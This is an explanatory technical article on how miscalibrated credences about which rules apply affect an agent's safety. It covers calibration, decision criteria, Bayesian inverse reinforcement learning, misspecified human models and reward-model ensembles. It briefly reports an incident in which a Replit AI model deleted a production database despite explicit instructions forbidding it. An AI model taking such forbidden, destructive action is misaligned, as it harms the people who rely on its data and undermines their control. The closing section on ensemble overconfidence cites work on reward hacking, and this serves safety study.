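# How errors in an agent's confidence about which rules apply affect its safety

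## Candidate rules, credences and decision criteria

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The people who deploy it supply the goal through written instructions, demonstrations, ratings of past behaviour or a formula that scores outcomes. These do not specify what people want in every situation, so several readings of the task often fit the agent's evidence. One remedy is to give the agent a probability for each reading and let it act on those probabilities. The agent then does not rely on a single guess, but its behaviour depends on the probabilities being roughly right and on the method that turns them into a choice. An agent that is too sure an action is allowed may take it when the true rule forbids it, while one that is too unsure may do little of use or keep interrupting people for permission.

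A *specification* is a complete statement of what the agent should do. It can be a set of rules, a logical formula or a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent's *credence* in a specification is its probability that the specification is the true one. The agent's *support* is the set of specifications in which it has a credence above zero.

*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes a robot that learns to set a dinner table by watching a person. If the person always puts down the dishes before the cutlery, the order may be a convention or a coincidence, and the robot should allow for both possibilities. In a small example from the paper, a formula that requires two steps in order has a credence of 0.3, and a looser one that requires only the second step has a credence of 0.7. Anything that satisfies the strict formula also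 satisfies the looser one, so the robot can satisfy both, but the choice is harder when the candidate formulas conflict.

Decision theory has a standard form for such problems. In the version in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026), an agent sees some evidence about a hidden state, and the payoff depends on both the state and the agent's action. Here the hidden state is which specification is true. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the term "specification uncertainty" for a closely related problem, in which a designer could in principle write down exactly what they want but has not yet spent the time to do so.

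### An agent that may delete old records

Suppose an agent is clearing a company's storage and finds old records. Rule P permits deleting them, and rule F forbids it. The agent can delete the records, leave them, or ask a person first.

| Action | Payoff if P is true | Payoff if F is true |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | +8 | +8 |

The evidence warrants a credence of 5% in F. An overconfident agent assigns it 1%, and an underconfident agent assigns it 20%. For simplicity, asking always scores +8, slightly less than deleting with permission.

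*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) contains a similar toy problem. An agent on a grid can fetch money, worth 10 under one reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under another. It initially considers the two functions equally likely and can find out which is correct by walking to a parent's square, losing 0.1 per turn. No outcome on that grid is ruinous, so the records case includes one worth −100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real loss of this kind, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Since those instructions were explicit, the incident is better evidence about the stakes than about misjudged credences.

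### Calibration

We can check a credence of 5% only over many cases, because in any single case F is either true or false. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*).

The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. In practice evaluators sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and compute

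ECE = Σ (n/N) · |f − c|,

where n is the number of predictions in a bin, N the total, c the average stated probability in the bin and f the frequency with which the event happened. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, offer a case small enough to do by hand. Half of a forecaster's predictions are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the event follows the first kind 20% of the time and the second kind 80% of the time. Each half is off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2 (which is not the same as a loss: someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast reaches 0.5 would do nothing differently with the corrected numbers).

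Suppose 1,000 storage jobs all present the evidence described above, and F is true in 50 of them. The agent that gives F a credence of 1% every time has an ECE of 0.04, while the agent that gives it 20% has an ECE of 0.15. ECE does not include payoffs, so it does not reflect that one of these errors is relevant to a loss of 100.

ECE also has technical problems. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common situations, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A predictor that gives 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. Changing its outputs slightly, to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, raises the ECE to 0.499. Binning does not fix this, because the result then swings between the two extremes depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Simeone adds that the common version of ECE scores only the most probable option. With two rules this is harmless, because any error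 in the probability of F is matched by an equal and opposite error in the probability of P. With ten candidate rules, the score can miss a serious mistake in how the remaining probability is divided among the nine less likely ones.

An agent can also be well calibrated without knowing which cases are forbidden. If F holds in 5% of all storage jobs, an agent that answers "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated, even if every forbidden case is in a folder marked for the legal department. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about a predictor that always returns the overall average.

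### Four ways for credences to be wrong

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) singles out overconfidence and underconfidence as the two main types of miscalibration. In the present setting they mean giving the favoured specification more, or less, probability than the evidence warrants. One operation produces both. Raise every credence q to a power γ, then divide by the total so that they again sum to one:

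new qᵢ = qᵢ^γ / Σⱼ qⱼ^γ.

A γ above 1 makes the credences more extreme, and a γ between 0 and 1 makes them flatter. With two candidates, this adjustment multiplies the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), by γ. It is then a special case of the function used in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023). The credences of both faulty agents in the records case come from adjusting the warranted 5% in this way.

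| Agent | γ | Credence in F | Odds against F | ECE over the 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 1.56 | 1% | 99 to 1 | 0.04 |
| Warranted | 1 | 5% | 19 to 1 | 0 |
| Underconfident | 0.47 | 20% | 4 to 1 | 0.15 |

The two errors are about the same size in odds, a factor of roughly five in each direction. Their ECEs differ greatly because a fivefold change in odds changes a probability near zero by only a small absolute amount.

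With more candidates, sharpening the credences reduces the lowest one by the largest proportion. For example, squaring and renormalising credences of 60%, 30% and 10% gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely candidate gains less than a third, while the least likely loses nearly four fifths. If the least likely rule is the dangerous one, sharpening leaves it with almost no credence. Taking square roots and renormalising instead gives about 47%, 33% and 19%.

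*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews statistical methods that deliberately raise the likelihood, the term through which data enter Bayes' rule, to a power w. This is the same operation as the one above if the agent starts with equal credences. In most of that work, w is set below 1 to guard against overconfidence.

Published figures usually give the exponent that would *correct* a set of probabilities, which is the reciprocal of the one that distorted them, so a value below 1 means that the predictions were too extreme. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for coronary artery disease that was built on patients from 18 European and American centres and then tested on patients in Innsbruck. Its slope, the medical name for this exponent, was 0.63. The model also overestimated risk in general, which is a separate fault.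 The overconfident agent above would need an exponent of 0.64, so its error is an ordinary size for a model used outside the setting where it was developed. People can be far more overconfident than this. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports exponents of about 0.28 for its participants' judgments in the first phase of an experiment.

An agent can also rank the candidates in the wrong order, with F on top when the evidence favours P. Raising the credences to a positive power can't fix this, because it preserves their order. The same fault can occur across cases, when an agent gives F more credence in the jobs where F is false than in those where it is true. The usual measure of ranking across cases is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happens has a higher stated probability than one in which it does not. Guthrie and Franck note that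 any monotone change to the probabilities leaves the AUC unchanged, so a model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from two British models of cardiovascular risk. The model with the slightly higher AUC (0.776 against 0.771) overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the other model, which was well calibrated.

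Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split in 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but their ability to tell successes from failures had improved only on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, not on one of general assistant work. This is only indirect evidence about credences in rules, because the study measured agents' confidence in their own success.

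The most serious error is to leave the true specification out of the candidates the agent considers. For example, the company's actual rule may allow deletion only once a backup exists, and the agent may never have considered such a rule. Its credence in the true specification is then zero, and stays zero when raised to any positive power. Jewson points out that more evidence does not generally help either. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that, for a finite list of candidates and under standard conditions, credences concentrate on the candidate closest to the truth as data accumulate. If none of the candidates is true, the agent therefore becomes nearly certain of a false rule.

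Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give an example of this with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm away because she wants it farther from her body. The robot represents distance from the table but not distance from people, so it concludes that she wants the arm nearer the table. Tracking uncertainty does not prevent this error, because the method compares the robot's hypotheses with one another without testing whether any of them is correct. A partial defence is to assign some probability to a wide range of hypotheses. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), an assistant books flights for a user, Alice, without knowing how she trades cost against time. It should keep some probability on every trade-off that would change the choice of flight, and check with her before booking. This works for trade-offs between things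 the assistant already represents, but it would not have helped the robot arm, which had no representation of distance from people.

### From credences to action

A *decision criterion* turns credences and payoffs into a choice of action. These are the main ones:

- The *expected-value criterion* picks the action with the highest payoff averaged over specifications by credence.
- The *most-likely criterion* acts as if the specification with the highest credence were certain.
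- The *chance-constrained criterion* keeps the most probable specifications until their credences sum to at least 1 − δ, for some small tolerance δ, and ignores the rest.
- The *worst-case criterion* picks the action whose lowest payoff over all specifications in the support is highest.
- *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action, over all specifications, is smallest.
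- *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, ranks actions by their average payoff over the worst fraction α of the probability.
- The *entropic criterion* ranks actions by −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the payoff and E the average by credence, and a smaller β is more pessimistic.

The names of these criteria vary between authors. Shah and colleagues use "minimum regret" for a rule that averages satisfaction weighted by credence, which is a form of the expected-value criterion and is different from minimax regret. Any of these criteria can treat *deferral*, asking a person or leaving the decision to one, as another action with its own payoff, like the +8 above.

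### Lost payoff and broken rules

When wrong credences lead to a poor choice, two natural measures of the damage are lost expected payoff and the frequency of violations. Lost expected payoff is the average payoff of the best action minus that of the action taken, with both averages computed from the warranted credences rather than the agent's own. The frequency of violations is how often the agent does something the true specification forbids.

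Lost payoff and rule violations can rank agents differently. At the warranted credence of 5% that rule F applies, deleting has an average payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, compared with 0 for leaving the records and 8 for asking. An agent that always deletes therefore loses 3.5 per job relative to asking, and an agent that always leaves the records loses 8. The second agent loses more but never breaks a rule, while the first breaks rule F in 50 jobs out of 1,000.

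A count of violations gives a trivial breach the same weight as a ruinous one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score how often agents break constraints separately from how much harm the breaches do. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average.

Another objection to lost payoff, from Marklund and colleagues, is that a shortfall from the best possible result may be a disaster or merely a missed opportunity. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened had nobody deployed it, and counting it as detrimental only if it is worse than that baseline. If the records would otherwise have stayed where they were, the baseline is 0. But they still average performance over the possible specifications, so the agent that always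 deletes, at +4.5, counts as beneficial.

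## Inferring rules from human behaviour

In the records case, the agent's evidence warrants a credence of 5% in the rule that forbids deletion. An agent may get such evidence by watching people who already know the rules. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the IRL systems already used at scale, for example in Google Maps and autonomous driving, generally return a single best-fitting reward function. *Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability distribution over reward functions, so it gives an agent credences directly.

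The same behaviour can have more than one explanation, as with the robot that learned to set the table. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that watching for longer may not help, since two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. They also note that an agent inferring people's wishes from their behaviour needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. The usual models are far simpler than people are, and any error in the model carries over into the agent's credences.

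### From choices to credences

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the inference. The agent knows which situations (*states*) can occur, which actions are available, and usually how each action changes the state, but it does not know the reward function R.

The agent begins with a *prior*, its credence in each candidate R before it has seen anyone act. For each candidate it works out Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Later rewards count for less: a *discount factor* of 0.95, for example, shrinks a reward by 5% for every step of delay. The agent then assumes that the person chooses among the available actions with probabilities

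P(a | s, R) = exp(b·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(b·Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. This is the softmax or *Boltzmann-rational* choice model, and b is the *rationality coefficient*. At b = 0 the person picks at random, and as b grows she picks the best action more and more reliably. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the coefficient as confidence in the optimality of the demonstrator. In most methods the designer has to choose its value.

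The *likelihood* of the demonstrations D under R is the product of these probabilities over all the observed choices. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the agent's credence in R after seeing the demonstrations:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D).

The likelihood also includes the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, but these are the same for every R, so they cancel out.

### What a wrong b does

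Suppose the storage agent has watched a clerk delete four minor files and keep one. For such files, deleting is worth 1 more than keeping if rule P is true, and 1 less if rule F is true. The agent initially considers the two rules equally likely.

The clerk deletes a file with probability e^b/(1 + e^b) under P and 1/(1 + e^b) under F. Each deletion therefore multiplies the odds in favour of P by e^b, and each kept file divides them by e^b. Four deletions and one kept file leave odds of e^(3b) to 1.

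| Assumed b | How often the clerk picks the better action | Odds on P | Credence in P | Credence in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62% | 4 to 1 | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 20 to 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 1.56 | 83% | 108 to 1 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 403 to 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% |

If the clerk's true coefficient b is 1, the warranted credence in F is about 5%, as in the records case. An agent that assumes 1.56 ends up with the overconfident agent's 1%, and one that assumes 0.47 ends up with the underconfident agent's 20%. The results match because the log-odds here are 3b, so multiplying b by some factor multiplies the log-odds by the same factor, as applying the exponent γ to the credences did earlier. An agent that assumes b = 2 expects to be wrong about once in 400 cases of this kind, but it is wrong about once in 21.

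The agent can't easily spot the mistake from the data, because the clerk's five choices are only 1.12 times as probable if b is 1 as if b is 2. An agent that started with equal credence in each value would end with a credence of 97.4% in P, between the two answers in the table.

Counting the same evidence more than once has a similar effect. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, which is correct only if the choices are independent once the reward function is fixed. If a faulty log lists each of the clerk's five decisions twice, the agent sees eight deletions and two kept files, and the odds become exp(6b). At b = 1 that is 403 to 1, exactly what it would have got by assuming b = 2. (With more than two actions, or unequal value gaps, the two errors no longer match exactly.)

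Real dependence between observations is less regular and can distort the agent's confidence more. If the four deleted files shared a folder and the clerk made one decision about all of them, the evidence is one decision to delete and one to keep. The warranted credence in P is then 50%, but the agent that counts files still arrives at 95.3%. Demonstrations of a route can cause a similar error, because a person who has misjudged the way may take several wrong turns for the same reason. The methods that Jewson reviews, which raise the likelihood to a power below 1, would reduce this overconfidence if the agent knew roughly how much of its evidence was repetition.

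### Is it safer to guess high or low?

Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong coefficients in an appendix to their 2026 paper, which introduces a method called QVIRL. They used *gridworlds*, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves between squares, and chose four values of b that produced clearly different behaviour, from random moves to optimal ones. They ran QVIRL with each value of b on demonstrations from each kind of expert, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeating the experiment over 30 random seeds. For each combination, they measured how much less probability the learner gave to the truly best action than the expert did.

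With little data, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than they really were. With more demonstrations, the choice of b explained more of the variation in the results. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appears better than overestimating it.

This fits the arithmetic of the clerk's files. A low b keeps the posterior close to the prior, which is sensible after one demonstration, whereas a high b makes the agent treat every slip as a sign of what the expert wants. But the experiment is limited evidence for a general rule, because it covers one method in small artificial worlds and scores predicted actions, not credences in reward functions. Like ECE, this score does not account for stakes.

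### Measuring the calibration of the posterior

The same paper also tests calibration more directly. A *90% credible interval* is a range that contains 90% of the posterior probability, so across many cases it should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Checking this requires knowing the true reward, which is easy in simulation. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 64-square gridworlds, gave every square a random reward, and produced five demonstrations of five steps per world, with b = 2.

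| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% |

ValueWalk, the method from the 2024 paper by Bajgar and colleagues, draws samples from the true posterior and serves as the reference. QVIRL and AVRIL, the latter from Chan and van der Schaar, are faster approximations. Speed matters because the original approach to Bayesian IRL has to solve a full planning problem, from rewards to Q, for each of what may be thousands of candidate reward functions. ValueWalk and QVIRL save time by working with Q first, since getting from Q back to the reward is much easier:

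R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − discount × (expected value of the best action in the next state).

AVRIL saves time by keeping a single estimate of Q and tying its distribution over rewards to that estimate, but this makes it less well calibrated, because the distribution leaves out much of the uncertainty about which behaviour is optimal. The user has to choose how strong the tie is. Bajgar and colleagues tested several settings in a world of nine squares. At 0.1, the method essentially returned the prior, as if it had seen no demonstrations. At 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2 in five squares, where the correct figure was between 40 and 64. At 0.5, it fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine. A small change in this setting can therefore move an agent from ignoring its evidence to near certainty.

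The good results for ValueWalk and QVIRL come from tests in which the researchers gave the learner the value of b that had generated the demonstrations and a prior that matched the way they had drawn the rewards. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025), which applies the same kind of test to a model of movement, explains that an exact posterior has correct coverage if the model is true, so any shortfall must come from the approximation. The test can't show whether the model is right about people. In the clerk example, the calculation was exact, but the credence was still wrong whenever b was wrong.

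### A small error in the model of the person

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the behavioural model needs to be. They studied *maximum likelihood*, which returns the single reward parameter θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. They measured the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the model predicts. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

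They first prove that an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. The result holds for any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and for any behavioural model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance ε above zero. In every such case, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within ε of the model in every state and for every θ, and for whom each demonstrated action is the most likely one. The squared error in the inferred θ is still more than half the largest squared distance between any two values of θ.

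In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers earn a higher reward. She picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and when it is, she is attracted to numbers extremely close to 1. This range is so narrow that the attraction barely changes her behaviour overall, but the learner's only observation falls within it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk in the proof is chosen after the fact to fit the data.

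Their positive result needs an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0, for the real person and for the model. Informally, an action that has become less attractive as θ rises cannot become more attractive again as θ rises further. Assuming also that the data pick out a unique θ, they prove that

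E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person ‖ model)],

where θ* is the true parameter and θ̂ the inferred one. The average on the left is over possible sets of demonstrations, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits.

The clerk example illustrates the bound. Let θ be the unknown gap in value between deleting and keeping, somewhere between −1 and 1. The true gap is 1 and the clerk's real coefficient b is 1, but the model assumes b = 2. The KL divergence is then 0.083 and c is 0.197, so the squared error is at most 0.84. With plenty of data, the learner settles on a gap of 0.5, because a gap of 0.5 at b = 2 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 at b = 1. The squared error is therefore 0.25. The learner underestimates the gap but still correctly infers that deleting is better.

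Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relied on the bound where its conditions fail could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

Their experiments are more reassuring. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer how much a simulated person valued reaching a goal when a smaller reward was available on the way. Some of these people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others gave too little weight to the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the learner had to infer the pad's location from players who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning. In each case, the error in the inferred reward was small when the KL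 divergence was small and rose gradually with it.

They also collected games from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players' pooled games, then gradually shifted the learner's model of the player from a near-optimal one towards that imitation. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more realistic. This is encouraging, but in all of these tasks the learner had to infer only one unknown number, so the tasks had little of the ambiguity of real preferences.

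The experiments are better evidence than the bounds Hong and colleagues derive for specific biases. For instance, Hong and colleagues show that if a person misjudges how actions change the state, the KL divergence is at most a constant times the size of the misjudgement. That constant is 75,000 for five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, which is roughly the setting of their gridworlds.

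### The case that IRL is highly sensitive

Skalse and Abate (2023) reach a much less optimistic conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They ask whether a learner with unlimited data would infer a reward function that ranks all *policies*, meaning complete rules for choosing actions, in the same order as the true one. If the learner assumes the softmax model, the ranking stays correct when the person follows that model in the same environment with a different b, but not under any other kind of error.

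The requirement is much easier to meet if it is weakened so that the inferred reward only has to agree with the true one about which policies are optimal. It is then enough that the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. But Skalse and Abate show that a model that assumes people are perfectly optimal tolerates no misspecification, even under this weaker requirement.

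A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate show that the softmax model keeps the error within ε if and only if, whatever the person's real reward function is, she behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of it.

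The condition is hard to satisfy. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state. They also prove that a behavioural model whose action probabilities vary continuously with the reward cannot guarantee an error below 1, even if the observed behaviour changes by an arbitrarily small amount. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to misspecification.

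A simple example explains the result about discounting. Suppose a person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Add 0.95x to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract x from the reward for continuing from there. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the two changes cancel, so x cannot be inferred from her behaviour. For an agent that plans with a factor of 0.94, the value of the detour changes by 0.01x. That is 0.1 when x is 10 and 10 when x is 1,000, and the theorem sets no limit on x.

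Errors about the effects of actions do not always need such large numbers. In another of their examples, a person moves around a slippery grid where an attempt to step right leads to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. She appears to like going right. But the reward might be +1 for each of these outcomes, or it might be −1 for a straight step and +2 for each diagonal one. Both average +1 on the slippery grid, and on a grid without slipping they recommend opposite directions. (Here the learner's mistake about the environment is large, though, so the example explains the mechanism better than it supports the claim about tiny errors.)

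### How the two sets of results fit together

The theorems can all be true because they are about different questions. Hong and colleagues bound the average error in a set of parameters, given a well-behaved model and data that identify those parameters. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function in a very large set, so a single bad pair breaks it. They acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that restricting the set might remove some bad pairs. In the discounting example, a prior that made rewards in the thousands very unlikely would limit the harm, provided it did not exclude the true reward.

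The two groups also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance used by Hong and colleagues can be large between two reward functions that differ only in scale, and tiny between two that rank everything in opposite orders. But Skalse and Abate's own measure doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If a clerk's reward for deleting is only 0.02 higher than for keeping, a learner that infers the reverse has made the largest possible error on their scale, although each wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.02.

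Whether a wrong b matters also depends on the question. Skalse and Abate show that it leaves the ranking of policies intact when data is unlimited. But when the agent has seen only five files, one value of b gives a credence of 5% in the dangerous rule and the other gives 0.25%. An agent that has to act on limited evidence can therefore be badly miscalibrated because of an error that would be harmless with unlimited data.

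Most of these results concern the single reward function that a learner settles on. A posterior over reward functions can behave quite differently. Suppose the nearly indifferent clerk deletes four files out of five, and the agent is comparing a gap of +0.02 with one of −0.02. Maximum likelihood picks +0.02. A Bayesian agent with b = 1 has odds of exp(0.06) in favour of +0.02, or a credence of 51.5%. If the true gap is −0.02, the point estimate is as wrong as it can be by Skalse and Abate's measure, but the credence is reasonable because the agent has learned so little from the five choices.

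More data removes this protection if the model is slightly wrong. At a gap of +0.02 and b = 1, the model predicts that the clerk deletes 50.5% of files. Suppose a small habit missing from the model lowers the actual rate to 49%. After 10,000 files, the agent has seen about 200 more files kept than deleted, and its odds are exp(4), or 55 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. *The Bayesian Way* describes this concentration on a false candidate. In this case, the theorems about point estimates show where the posterior ends up, but not how confident the agent should be along the way.

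Bajgar and colleagues suggest treating b as one more unknown and learning it along with the reward. A learner can't learn the whole behavioural model this way without further assumptions. In their long 2024 article, Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that learning both the model and the reward from a single stream of behaviour always admits degenerate solutions if the learner relies only on a preference for the simplest joint explanation. If a clerk keeps a file, for example, the learner could infer that she wants it kept, or that she wants it deleted but is bad at acting on her goals.

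It would help if the agent first gathered separate evidence about the clerk by watching her handle files where everyone knows the rule and the loss from a mistake is again 1. If she makes the right choice 73% of the time, b is about 1. The agent would need about 36 such files on average to favour b = 1 over b = 2 by 20 to 1, seven times as many as it used to form its opinion about the rule.

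## What disagreement between reward models measures

Developers who train language models often supply the specification as a *reward model*, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. They usually start from a *pretrained* language model, one that has already learned to predict text, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then *fine-tune* the network (train it further) on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI system has picked the better one. The usual training method assumes that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

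P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax model of choice from Bayesian IRL with two options and b set to 1. Every setting of the network's parameters is a candidate reward function, so there are far too many candidates to compute an exact posterior like the one for the clerk's files. Training returns only the setting that makes the recorded choices most probable.

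An *ensemble* is a simple substitute for the missing credences. The developer trains several reward models, treats each as a candidate specification with equal credence, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Credences assigned this way are very coarse. With five models, rule F in the records case can have a credence of 0%, 20% or 40%, but not 5%, and if all five score deleting above leaving, F gets 0%. Developers therefore tend to use the mean of the models' scores as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty.

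The spread between reward models' scores should reflect only what the models have not learned. It should not include disagreement among people, which more data would not remove. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measures these separately. Each of its three models outputs a mean and a variance for the ratings a response would get, and the variance represents noise in human preferences. The largest gap between the models' scores represents lack of knowledge.

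### How the members come to differ

Models trained identically on identical data would be copies of one another, so something has to vary.

| What varies | What the members still share |
|---|---|
| The sample of training comparisons | The pretrained model and the people who made the judgments |
| Small networks ("heads") on top of one frozen language model | Everything the frozen model computes |
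| The random seed for fine-tuning | The pretrained model and the comparisons |
| The random seed for pretraining | Usually the pretraining text and the comparisons |

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, combined two of these methods. They gave each ensemble member a new random final layer and, for each member, randomly counted each comparison twice or dropped it, with equal probability. They then fine-tuned the whole network. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, tested designs that need less compute, including an ensemble of 20 heads on one frozen language model. Another design trains eight *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that modify every layer of the language model. A third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network 20 times with different random parts switched off.

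The heads need two penalties during training. One discourages them from moving far from their random starting values, which stops them from all converging on the same function. The other keeps the scores centred on zero, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores. Without it, two heads could agree about every comparison but still have a large spread because one scored everything ten points higher.

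Varying the pretraining seed takes much more compute, because it requires pretraining several language models. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles that varied the pretraining seed generalized better than ones that varied only the fine-tuning seed, though all members of an ensemble still shared some failures.

### A Bayesian last layer

The main alternative to an ensemble keeps one language model frozen and is Bayesian only about the final layer. The frozen model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an *embedding*, and the score is a weighted sum θ·z. The designer puts a normal prior on the weights θ and approximates the posterior with another normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. The uncertainty of a score is then

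u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior.

Suppose embeddings have two features, λ is 1, and the data contain 100 comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 in feature A and not at all in feature B. A response with one unit of A has an uncertainty of 1/√101, about 0.1, while a response with one unit of B has an uncertainty of 1, because the data contain nothing about B. It is sensible for the uncertainty to be higher for B, but this depends on the embedding representing the feature. If the frozen model does not encode whether a folder is marked for the legal department, the marking affects neither the score nor the uncertainty.

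The formula above is also simplified. The full formula multiplies each term in the sum by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. Yang and colleagues, following earlier work, leave this factor out to save computation. Because the factor is never more than a quarter, leaving it out amounts to counting every comparison at least four times, which understates the uncertainty. In the example, the full formula gives an uncertainty of at least 0.2 for feature A.

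### Why shared errors make an ensemble overconfident

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out what an ensemble's spread can measure. Suppose J reward models score a response, and each score is the response's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero over the responses under consideration, each has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

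Var(mean error) = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. True quality cancels out of it, and so does any error that all the models make. Its expected value is

E(disagreement) = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

Disagreement and the error of the mean add up to σ², so disagreement is the part of the error that averaging removes. For models of a given accuracy, when ρ rises, disagreement shrinks and the error of the mean grows.

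For five models with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the mean has an error variance of 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, and the expected disagreement is 0.32. Someone who assumes independent errors would estimate each model's variance as 0.32 × 5/4 = 0.4 and divide by five to get 0.08 for the mean, which is less than an eighth of the true variance.

| Models | True variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Variance if one assumes independence |
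|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.604 | 0.396 | 0.004 |

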